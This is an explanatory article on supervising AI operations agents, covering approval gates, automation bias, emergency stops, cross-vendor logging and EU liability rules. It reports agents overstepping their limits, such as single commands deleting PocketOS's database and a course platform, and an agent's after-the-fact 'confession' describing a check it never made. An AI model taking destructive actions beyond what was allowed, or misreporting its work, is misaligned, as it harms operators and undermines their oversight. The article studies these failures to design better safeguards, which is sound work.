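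The team that runs Kiro's servers also uses an agent to investigate alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data and that the team can require approval for the rest. The safety of such an agent still depends on what the other 3.1% can do. An investigation with 50 tool calls would include one or two of these, and PocketOS lost its database to a single call.

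Operations agents are also likely to come across credentials, because they read configuration files, logs and tickets. An agent that is supposed to be read-only may still be able to make changes if it can run arbitrary commands on a machine where someone has stored a powerful token. This may also be true of an agent that its vendor describes as an L2 investigator.

The lesson applies more directly to agents that make repairs, because two of the worst losses came from ordinary operations jobs, fixing a mismatched credential and cleaning up duplicate servers. An operations agent would also do these jobs during outages, when the system is already behaving strangely and people are in a hurry. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, wants agents to respond to alarms first and call a person only when they can't solve the problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents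 are coming*, compares this to automating a control system with what may be the most complex software people have ever built, and expects strange new incidents as a result.

That is a forecast these cases can't confirm. None of them involved an operations product, but that shouldn't reassure customers, because operations products that can make repairs have had little time to cause this kind of damage. AWS's agent, for example, couldn't make repairs until after all four cases had happened.

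## Can people supervise agents that work faster than they do?

People can supervise a fast agent if they decide in advance what it may do alone and save their attention for the few actions that could do lasting harm. They can't carefully check every action of an agent that proposes one a minute. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which people approved a clearly dangerous command about six times out of seven.

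### Approving, watching and setting policy

A person can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent and stop it if needed, or set a policy and review only the exceptions.

| Way of supervising | What the person has to know | How much time there is |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | What this change will do, and whether the diagnosis behind it is right | As long as the reviewer wants, but any outage continues meanwhile |
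| Watching, with the power to stop | What the system is doing now, and what a change going wrong looks like | From the first sign of trouble until the damage is done |
| Setting policy and reviewing exceptions | Which kinds of action are safe, and under which conditions | Days for the policy, and usually minutes for an urgent exception |

Before approving the rollback in the payment incident, an engineer has to judge whether release 4.2 is the cause and whether release 4.1 can still read the database. A2A's AUTH_REQUIRED state lets the agent wait indefinitely for this decision, but customers are trying to pay in the meantime.

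An engineer who only watches the agent has to notice that a repaired server isn't recovering before the agent moves on to the next one. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have noticed the problem in time.

A team can let an agent act immediately by setting a policy in advance, for example that the agent may roll back any release less than a day old that hasn't changed the database. But a mistake in the policy affects every incident it covers, and the people who write it have to anticipate those incidents.

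### How many reviewers does an approval gate need?

Suppose a company's agents propose 60 changes an hour, and a proper review takes four minutes. The reviewer reads the change, opens the evidence and checks what else depends on the target. The work comes to

60 × 4 = 240 minutes per hour

which takes four full-time reviewers. Covering nights and weekends with people who work 40 hours a week would take about 17.

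Four reviewers would have no spare capacity, so they would never catch up after a burst of requests. With five, the average wait before a review begins would be about two minutes, according to a standard queueing formula that assumes requests arrive at random and review times vary a good deal.

Most teams have one engineer on call. At 60 requests an hour, that engineer can spend one minute on each, which is enough to read the command but not to open the traces behind it. If each review takes four minutes, the engineer finishes 15 an hour and the other 45 requests wait. After an eight-hour shift, 360 changes would be waiting, which would take another 24 hours to review. During an outage, most people would probably choose the faster review, and the gate would still record a human approval for every change.

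### Why automation leaves people the hardest work

People had trouble supervising automation long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and flight decks where designers considered operators unreliable and tried to replace them, but still left them the tasks the designers didn't know how to automate. These usually include taking over when the automation fails, which requires more skill than normal operation because something is already wrong.

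Automation also removes the practice that builds this skill. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a process works only by working with it and seeing the results, and that they recall this knowledge less easily the less often they need it. They also lose track of the current state of the process. Operators who controlled a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone called in during an emergency has to make decisions without that preparation.

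Watching the automation is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. A computer may also weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

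The loss of practice could be severe in IT operations. If eight engineers share ten incidents a month, each handles 15 a year. If an agent resolves nine out of ten, each engineer handles only one or two a year, and those will tend to be the hardest, such as slowdowns in which every component looks healthy.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies, and not all of it applies to software. For example, rolling back a release doesn't require the fine timing that manual control does. But Bainbridge also worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have, and that concern applies well to software. Today's senior engineers learned to diagnose faults by hand, and a new engineer whose agent does most of the diagnosis may not learn how.

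Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend first considering how each choice affects the people who still work with the system, then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

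An agent that investigates alone and waits for approval automates the first two functions almost completely and leaves the choice of action to a person. This division is less safe than it looks because the person no longer does the work that would inform the choice. An engineer who only receives a request to approve the rollback of release 4.2 depends on that request to know why the release is suspect and what is still uncertain. They would have known both if they had compared the old and new payment servers themselves.

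### Do people really check what they approve?

Approval fatigue means paying less attention to requests after approving many of them. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports 93%. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

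The experiment is better evidence because the right answer was known. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Anthropic also ran the commands past *auto mode*, in which a classifier built on a language model decides whether each action may go ahead. The published totals give this breakdown:

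| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught only six more commands out of 1,053 than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue probably explains much of this decline, though people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

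The testers had less reason to be careful than an engineer on call, since they weren't working on their own systems. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The classifier did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had consented to.

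Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

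Anthropic sees this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, although the experienced group leaves out people who tried the product and gave up on it. Watching also suits programming better than operations, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, while an engineer who interrupts an agent after it has deleted a database is too late to prevent the damage.

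*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code in public software projects over about seven months. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the code in the earlier half of their period and 36.8% in the later half. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

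Yu and colleagues think habituation is the more likely explanation for the rise in approvals, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the agents improved or that reviewers learned the agents' code was good. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

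### How often do people accept a wrong diagnosis?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It leads to two kinds of error, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, an engineer might roll back a healthy release because an agent wrongly identified it as the cause of a fault. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine didn't report.

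People who rely on an automated aid can often miss problems that it doesn't report. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, while people without one missed 3%, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). The closest equivalent in IT operations is a night when the agent raises no alerts and nobody looks at the graphs.

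Wrong advice also misleads experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert's estimate crossed a threshold to the AI's side. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and replaced 38 correct judgements with wrong ones. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

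The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of all assessments, but this figure understates how persuasive wrong advice was. Experts could make such a switch only when the AI was wrong and their first judgement was right, so they must have switched in more than 7% of those cases.

Other experiments found less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. In several of the nine, online workers judged matters they knew little about and had no stake in. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. An on-call engineer is more like those experts, and would probably do better than Anthropic's testers. But the experts in these studies weren't answering dozens of requests in a night, as an on-call engineer might.

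D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, studied real operations work at AWS. For 17 weeks, an agent commented on each of the 232 tickets that a team of eight on-call engineers received, and the engineers made the decisions. The agent posted its first comment after a median of 36 seconds. Alarm tickets stayed open for an average of about 4.2 days in the first half of the study and 4.7 days in the second, so the agent's speed doesn't seem to have affected how long tickets took to resolve. D'Antonio and Xie had no comparison group and didn't measure how often engineers accepted a wrong suggestion.

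### Should people leave individual decisions to the agent?

The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) describes its own path towards "no-human operations". In late 2024, its agents suggested a reply to each ticket and a person handled it. By the third quarter of 2025, agents were answering low-risk requests first, and people stepped in when an agent's confidence was low. According to Thoughtworks, a main risk of that stage is that reviewers may approve the agent's output without examining it.

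In September 2026, Thoughtworks' AI practice decided to move all its request-sorting agents to small, fast models that classify and decide but don't write open-ended text. Each request then leads to either an automatic repair or an escalation. People set the limits, provide the context and judge whether the whole system behaves as intended, but don't routinely intervene in individual tasks.

This approach doesn't rely on a tired reviewer to catch mistakes. But as Thoughtworks acknowledges, it moves the risk to the *control plane*, the layer of models, rules and gates that governs the automation. A bad rule can then cause the same mistake in every similar incident. People also see only the cases that the system escalates, so they may never see a fault that it wrongly classifies as routine. Thoughtworks doesn't report how often its agents make a wrong repair or fail to escalate.

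Others want a person to make high-stakes decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its classifier beat the testers. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, argues in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that automated responders can't yet replace human judgement, partly because they struggle to tell causation from correlation.

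Formal approval isn't always useful. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites DORA research in which approval by outside change boards slowed delivery without lowering the rate of failed changes. An outside board usually knows less about a service than the engineer on call, so this is stronger evidence against approval by outsiders than against approval in general.

Whether a gate is worth having depends on what the delay costs. It pays for itself if

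q × p × H > w

where p is the probability that the proposed action is harmful, q is the chance that the reviewer would catch a harmful one, H is the harm, and w is the cost of waiting. Suppose an on-call engineer needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and review a request, and that harm is measured in minutes of outage. The other numbers here are made up for illustration.

| | Rolling back a release | Deleting the orders table |
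|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is harmful | 5% | 1% |
| Harm if it is | 30 minutes | 10,000 minutes, about a week |
| Saved by a reviewer who catches half | 0.75 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Saved by a reviewer who catches 13.6% | 0.2 minutes | 14 minutes |

With these numbers, waiting for approval of the rollback does far more harm than it prevents. An overload also tends to grow during the wait. This supports Thoughtworks' approach for reversible repairs. Bainbridge likewise argued that failures that happen within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

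Waiting for someone to review the deletion is worthwhile if the reviewer is attentive, but not quite if the reviewer is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. In practice, a company rarely needs to delete a table during an outage, so waiting does almost no harm and a review makes sense. But a review alone isn't enough. Grigorev was watching when his agent announced the command that destroyed the course platform, and he let it continue. A delay before a deletion takes effect, like Railway's, doesn't require anyone to be alert when the agent issues the command.

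Neither position works well for an action that is both urgent and irreversible. Suppose the payment database fails and its standby copy is a few seconds behind. Switching to the copy may permanently lose the latest orders, but waiting means customers can't place new ones. The company can decide beforehand how much it is willing to lose. For example, it could let the agent switch if the copy is less than five seconds behind and otherwise require a person to decide. A person still makes the important judgement, but with more time and better information than they would have at 02:10.

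### Setting gates by what an action can damage

A gate can depend on whether someone can undo the action and on its blast radius.

| | Small blast radius | Large blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent acts, and people check a sample later: rolling back one payment server | The agent works in stages with automatic checks, and a person approves the wider change unless waiting would do more harm: rolling back all 20 servers |
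| Irreversible | A person approves: sending one customer an outage notice | The agent can't do it alone, and two people approve after checking a backup: deleting the orders table |

The gate has to add up related actions, because an agent could otherwise roll back all 20 servers as 20 small changes.

This could make the reviewing manageable. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents using Claude, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. If the same share applied to the 60 changes an hour, a reviewer would get about one irreversible action every two hours. Even at ten times that share, four-minute reviews would take about 19 minutes of each hour. The sample covered all kinds of work and Claude classified the actions, so a company should first measure the share for its own agents.

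### What should the reviewer see?

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that explanations of an AI's advice can make people rely on it too much. Explanations help when checking the advice is easier than solving the problem alone. An engineer can check a claim about release 4.2 in seconds with a graph comparing old and new payment servers, whereas a persuasive paragraph could do more harm than good.

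A request to approve the rollback could show

- exactly which servers and data the change affects,
- the observation that points to the release and not to the database,
- any causes that the agent hasn't ruled out,
- how to undo the change,
- what will probably happen if nobody acts for 15 minutes.

Each item should link to the original record. Similarly, Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous.

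People may also examine a plan more carefully than a series of commands. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of single actions. Many of those rejections were probably about preferences rather than danger, so the gap doesn't measure safety. Still, an engineer can judge "return one server to release 4.1, check garbage collection, then continue" more easily than 20 separate commands.

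For the riskiest decisions, the software could prompt the engineer to write down a likely cause before showing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. This step takes time, so it suits deleting data better than an urgent rollback.

A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a harmful-looking request that can't run. If reviewers caught 40 out of 50 such requests, their true detection rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. The company should tell reviewers afterwards which requests were tests. Bainbridge warned against making automation fail more often to keep people alert, because people would stop trusting it. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone check long runs of approvals.

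### Keeping people able to take over

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. An operations team could do both, with engineers diagnosing some incidents before seeing the agent's findings and working through recorded incidents in a test environment. If the eight engineers diagnosed three of their ten monthly incidents themselves, each would diagnose four or five a year instead of one or two. Some of those incidents would last longer, so the team should choose minor ones.

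Drills should include a wrong diagnosis from the agent and a night when the agent is unavailable. Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, and written procedures can't cover every case, so Bainbridge advised teaching general problem-solving strategies. The most reliable automation may need the largest investment in training, since it gives people the least practice.

Writing documentation is a poor substitute for skill in diagnosis. In the first eight weeks of D'Antonio and Xie's study, the team's runbook documentation grew from about 61,000 words to 76,000. The extra documentation may help the next engineer, but it doesn't show that anyone became better at diagnosis. Bainbridge noted that operators who had to keep a log could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

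### A stop control that reaches another vendor's agent

If a deployment agent runs on another company's servers, the customer can't switch it off directly, and an A2A cancellation is only a request. A dependable stop therefore has to work at the systems the agent changes, which the customer controls. It could take four steps:

1. The policy broker refuses all further changes from the agent.
2. The customer revokes the agent's credentials and any that it passed to other agents. Some systems accept a token until it expires, so short expiry times help here too.
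3. The customer's software requests cancellation of every open task, including tasks the agent delegated.
4. An engineer checks which operations are still running. Kubernetes, for example, will go on installing a release after the agent that requested it has lost access.

If stopping an agent leaves a rollback half done, someone has to finish or undo it using a credential that the stop didn't revoke.

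Being able to stop an agent is useful only if the agent works slowly enough for a person to react. Suppose an agent is changing 20 payment servers, and an engineer needs five minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent. If the agent changes one server every two minutes, three will have changed by then. If it changes one every ten seconds, it will have finished all 20 in less than four minutes. A single command can delete a database, so protection against that has to be in place before the command runs.

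Teams should test an agent's emergency stop during drills and measure the time until the agent's last change ends. Delta Air Lines' switch blocks traffic to an agent within seconds, but work the agent has already started elsewhere may keep running. The stop should also work when the company's usual login system is down, since the agent may have broken that system.

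## Who is responsible for an agent's action, and can it be traced?

The customer is usually responsible for what an operations agent does to the customer's systems, even if a vendor's agent made the mistake. The customer may recover part of the loss from the vendors, but only if it can show which agent caused the harm. Each vendor logs only its own part of the work, so the customer has to arrange beforehand for the logs to be matched up.

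### One change in four logs

Suppose the team replaces the faulty payment release with 4.3, which limits the cache's size and fixes an old bug in 4.1 that sometimes caused double charges. By now the customer has a policy that lets the cloud vendor's agent roll back any release that is less than a day old and hasn't changed the database.

That night, checkout slows down because the database is overloaded. The monitoring vendor's agent wrongly attributes the slowdown to release 4.3. The cloud vendor's agent rolls the servers back to release 4.1, and the ticketing vendor's agent records the change. Over the next 40 minutes, 600 customers pay twice, and checkout is still slow.

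| Log | What it records | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring vendor | Task `t-92`, the traces the agent read, the report it sent | What anyone did because of the report |
| Cloud vendor | The question, the report, the policy check, the command to install 4.1 | The traces behind the report |
| Ticketing vendor | Task `t-318`, change CHG-1077, "Cause: release 4.3" | Whether anyone had tested the cause |
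| Customer's deployment system | Release 4.1 installed at 02:24 by the account `cloud-agent` | Why, and on whose authority |

An engineer investigating the double charges starts with the last row. The account name identifies the cloud vendor, and the time helps find the matching entry in that vendor's log. That entry leads to task `t-92`, but the traces behind the report are in the monitoring vendor's systems, and A2A gives the customer no right to see them.

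The task may also be gone. Ghumare warns that A2A's development kit keeps tasks in memory by default, so a restart erases them unless the vendor has set up a database. If the vendor did store them, someone who has lost a task's identifier can look for it with an operation in version 1.0 that lists every task a client is allowed to see.

### Identifiers that join the logs

The simplest remedy is for the customer to create one identifier per incident, such as INC-77, and require every agent to copy it into its messages, tool calls and logs. A2A identifiers can't link these records across vendors, because the monitoring and ticketing agents each issued a different one (`t-92` and `t-318`). They are still useful within each vendor's part, and Ghumare advises developers to attach task and context identifiers to their traces before they have many agents.

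OpenTelemetry's tracing works in a similar way. A request carries a trace identifier from one service to the next, and each service adds *spans*, records of single timed operations, under that identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.41 of the conventions separates calls to a remote agent from calls that run inside the same software. A simplified trace of the payment incident might look like this:

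```text
trace 7f3a
  invoke_agent  cloud-agent                  local
    invoke_agent  monitoring-agent           remote, 4 minutes
      execute_tool  read_traces              inside the other vendor
    execute_tool  install_release 4.1
```

The `read_traces` line appears only if the monitoring vendor continues the customer's trace and shares its spans. Otherwise the customer sees a four-minute call but not the steps inside it. OpenTelemetry marks these conventions as in development, so two vendors on different versions may record the same call differently.

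Products that display agents' work often depend on a conversation identifier. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, requires the identifier to group a session's spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording it when it is readily available to the software. But each vendor may start its own conversation, so the customer still needs INC-77 to link them.

A trace is also a poor audit log, because monitoring products often keep only a sample. That is fine for finding slow requests, but a log of changes has to be complete. The customer also has to trust that a vendor in a dispute hasn't edited its own log. One protection is to give each record a fingerprint that depends on all the earlier ones:

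hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ + recordₙ)

Each record in the log has a fingerprint, a short code computed from the record's text and the previous record's fingerprint. If someone alters record 5, its fingerprint and all later ones change. A vendor that sends the customer its latest fingerprint every hour therefore can't secretly rewrite the records up to that point. It could still leave something out when it first writes the log, so the customer should keep its own copies of the reports it receives.

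### On whose behalf did the agent act?

The deployment system recorded only the account `cloud-agent`. AWS records a directed action under the operator who approved it, but nobody approved this particular rollback at 02:24. The log should therefore name the agent, the policy version and the person responsible for the policy.

A credential can carry some of this. OAuth's standard for exchanging tokens, RFC 8693, distinguishes *impersonation*, in which an agent's token looks just like the person's, from *delegation*, in which the token names both. A delegated token for the rollback could include:

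```json
{"sub": "payments-lead",
 "act": {"sub": "cloud-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "incident-coordinator"}}}
```

The first `sub` identifies the person the agents act for. The outer `act` identifies the agent now using the token, and the inner `act` identifies the agent that passed the work on, which here is the customer's own coordinating agent. If the deployment system logs these fields, an engineer can see where the authority came from.

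The monitoring agent doesn't appear in this token because it supplied information but no authority. But its report led to the rollback, so the customer needs the trace as well as the token. A log of permissions alone would leave out the agent that made the first mistake.

### Why not ask the agent?

An engineer could ask the cloud agent why it rolled back the release, but the answer would be weak evidence, like the "confession" of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. The model has no record of the computation behind its earlier decision, so it may describe a check it never made.

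The recorded messages, tool calls and results are better evidence. They show what the agent had in its input and what it did, though not which piece of the input was decisive. A replay can help with that. Suppose engineers run the same model 100 times on the recorded input, and it rolls back the release 95 times. They remove the monitoring agent's report and run it another 100 times, and it rolls back the release 19 times. If the report never prevents a rollback, the share of rollbacks that happened because of it is

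(0.95 − 0.19) / 0.95 = 0.80

This would be useful in a dispute between vendors, because it suggests that without the report, the cloud agent would probably have left the release alone. It works only if the cloud vendor has kept the complete input and can still run the same model with the same settings. Since vendors often replace their models, a customer should ask for both in the contract.

### When is an operations agent "high-risk" under the EU AI Act?

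The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" systems. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, gives three conditions that an AI system for critical infrastructure has to meet:

- its intended use is as a *safety component*,
- that use concerns the management and operation of critical infrastructure, which includes digital infrastructure such as cloud services and data centres,
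- an EU country has designated the company using it as a "critical entity".

The first condition excludes most operations agents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks of physical harm to people or property. The definition covers systems that control the fire alarms in a cloud data centre, but not those that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load. The high-risk rules therefore don't apply to the payment agents or to an agent that rolls back software across a whole cloud region, though they might apply to one that keeps a data centre from overheating.

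This is a narrow reading. The Act's recital gives two reasons for the category: danger to life and health, and "appreciable disruptions" to social and economic life. AWS's DynamoDB outage in October 2025 disrupted many services without damaging a building. The Commission argues that the Act is a product-safety law, so "safety" must mean physical safety. Other EU laws cover outages, but they don't set design requirements for the agent.

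The Commission classifies a system only by its purpose, so a provider can't make a high-risk system "low risk" by adding a human approval step. The draft also treats linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so a company can't avoid the classification by dividing the work among them.

Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile with this. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an official help page, gives anomaly detection that supports decisions about an electricity grid's stability as an example of a high-risk system. It lists anomaly detection on the same kind of data as not high-risk, partly because a human operator checks the results. A company with a similar monitoring agent could find support for either classification.

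#### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Under its recitals, systems intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not have a safety function. Most operations agents fit that description.

But the new Article 6(1b), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes any AI system a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety". Suppose a cloud provider's agent takes a hospital's patient records offline. Patients could be harmed, but the agent probably wouldn't count as a safety component under the Commission's draft test, because nothing physical has broken in the data centre. The Commission wrote that draft before the Omnibus became law, and plans to adopt the final guidelines by the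 end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The final guidelines won't be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for the new Article 6(1a), which excludes optimisation and automation, and for two related provisions. If that is right, the high-risk duties will apply for eight months before those clarifications do.

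Systems in use before a cutoff date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. McCann FitzGerald gives the cutoff as 2 December 2027, while the European Commission's draft still gives the original date of 2 August 2026. A vendor could lose the exemption by giving its agent new powers to change systems.

#### What Article 14 would require

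For the few agents that do qualify, Article 14 of the Act requires a design that people can oversee. The people overseeing an agent must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override a decision, and stop the system "in a safe state". If the agent runs a data centre's cooling, the provider has to build a fallback, such as fixed cooling at full power, because switching off the fans would not be safe.

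*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises how the Act divides this work. The Act mainly requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible, although the system's design and the context of its use also cause the bias. A vendor can put a warning on the approval screen, for example, but the customer decides whether one engineer gets five requests a night or 300. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that other high-risk duties cover risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping, so the law would also require logs for these agents.

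A customer can become the provider without meaning to. If a data-centre company gives a general operations agent control of the fire alarms, it changes the agent's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor must then share documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly prohibited turning the agent into a high-risk system. The customer should check for that clause before connecting the agent to anything. Vendors can't rely on the clause if their advertising promotes the prohibited use, because the Commission reads the terms together with the sales material.

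One duty already applies to ordinary operations agents. Article 4 requires both vendors and customers to take measures that support their staff's understanding of the AI systems they use. Under the Omnibus, companies no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of understanding.

### Who answers to the regulators for a supplier's mistake?

Two other EU laws matter more for the payment incident, and both apply whether a person or an agent made the change.

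DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial companies, has applied since January 2025. If the customer is a licensed payment company, under DORA it remains fully responsible for its own obligations even when it relies on a technology supplier. European supervisors oversee the most critical suppliers directly, but this doesn't reduce the customer's responsibility. If the incident counts as major, the company must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying it that way, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. The company must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours and a final one about a month after that.

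NIS2, the directive on network security, covers many other companies, including cloud providers, data centres and firms that manage IT for others. It works through national laws, so details vary by country. It requires companies to manage the risks from their suppliers and requires their management to approve the security measures. As adopted in 2022, it requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Financial companies follow DORA's reporting rules instead.

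The final report under either law has to address the root cause, so the payment company would need the traces behind task `t-92` within weeks. DORA helps by requiring contracts with technology suppliers to provide for assistance during an incident, free or at a price agreed in advance. A company outside DORA's scope has to negotiate such assistance itself.

Much of the remaining guidance is voluntary, including the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, under which organisations should limit an agent's powers in advance and keep people accountable for it. In 2023 the UK and US cyber agencies, with partners in other countries, published guidelines for developing secure AI. Developers following them should take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes. A customer can't enforce these guidelines, but it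 can write such requirements into a contract, which would make them binding on the vendor.

### What a contract usually leaves with the customer

A service-level agreement may not help the customer when a diagnosis is wrong. These agreements typically guarantee that a service will be available, and the monitoring agent was available all night. Unless the contract also requires a certain quality of diagnosis, or reasonable care in producing it, the customer may have no clear breach of contract to claim.

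Standard software contracts also tend to cap the damages a vendor pays, often at the previous year's fees, and many exclude lost profits. Suppose the double charges and the longer outage cost the payment company €300,000. It pays the monitoring vendor €60,000 a year and the cloud vendor €30,000 for its agent. With caps at one year's fees, the company could recover at most €90,000, or 30% of the loss, even if both vendors admitted fault.

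Vendors set such caps because they can't see how much money passes through each customer's systems, and they would have to charge far more if they insured every customer against every outage. But under a cap, the company that builds the agent bears only a small part of the harm from its mistakes. A customer could ask for a higher cap just for actions outside the agreed policy, since the vendor can prevent those.

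### Who pays for the double charges?

The payment company has to refund its customers first, because they have no contract with the vendors and didn't choose the agents. Whether the company can then recover any of the money depends on the contracts, national law and what the joined logs show.

| What the logs show | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|
| The monitoring agent's own traces pointed to the database, but it reported release 4.3 as certain | Monitoring vendor |
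| The report gave a 60% probability, the policy required a tested cause, and the cloud agent ignored that condition | Cloud vendor |
| Release 4.3 was three days old, so the policy didn't allow the rollback | Cloud vendor |
| The report stated its doubts, and the policy allowed a rollback for any likely cause | Customer |

The customer's approval of the policy is a good defence for the cloud vendor in the last row. The customer had decided that a quick rollback was worth the risk of a wrong one, and the agent did what the policy allowed. The approval is a poor defence in the second and third rows, because the customer never approved those rollbacks.

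The monitoring vendor would probably argue that it sells advice, and that somebody should have checked the diagnosis before acting. This argument is fair if the product is for engineers who read its reports, but weaker if the vendor advertises that other companies' agents can act on its findings, because it then knew the findings might go unchecked.

The case in the first row is the hardest for the customer to prove, because the evidence is in the monitoring vendor's own log. The cloud vendor can also say that it relied on a supplier the customer had chosen. The two vendors may have no contract with each other, so the customer has to claim against each one separately, and each can blame the other.

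A customer could avoid some of this by making one vendor responsible for the outcome of every automatic repair and for the diagnoses it gets from other vendors. If that were the cloud vendor, it would have to negotiate access to the monitoring vendor's evidence and would charge for the added risk. It would also have a good reason to check whether the database was slow before rolling anything back.
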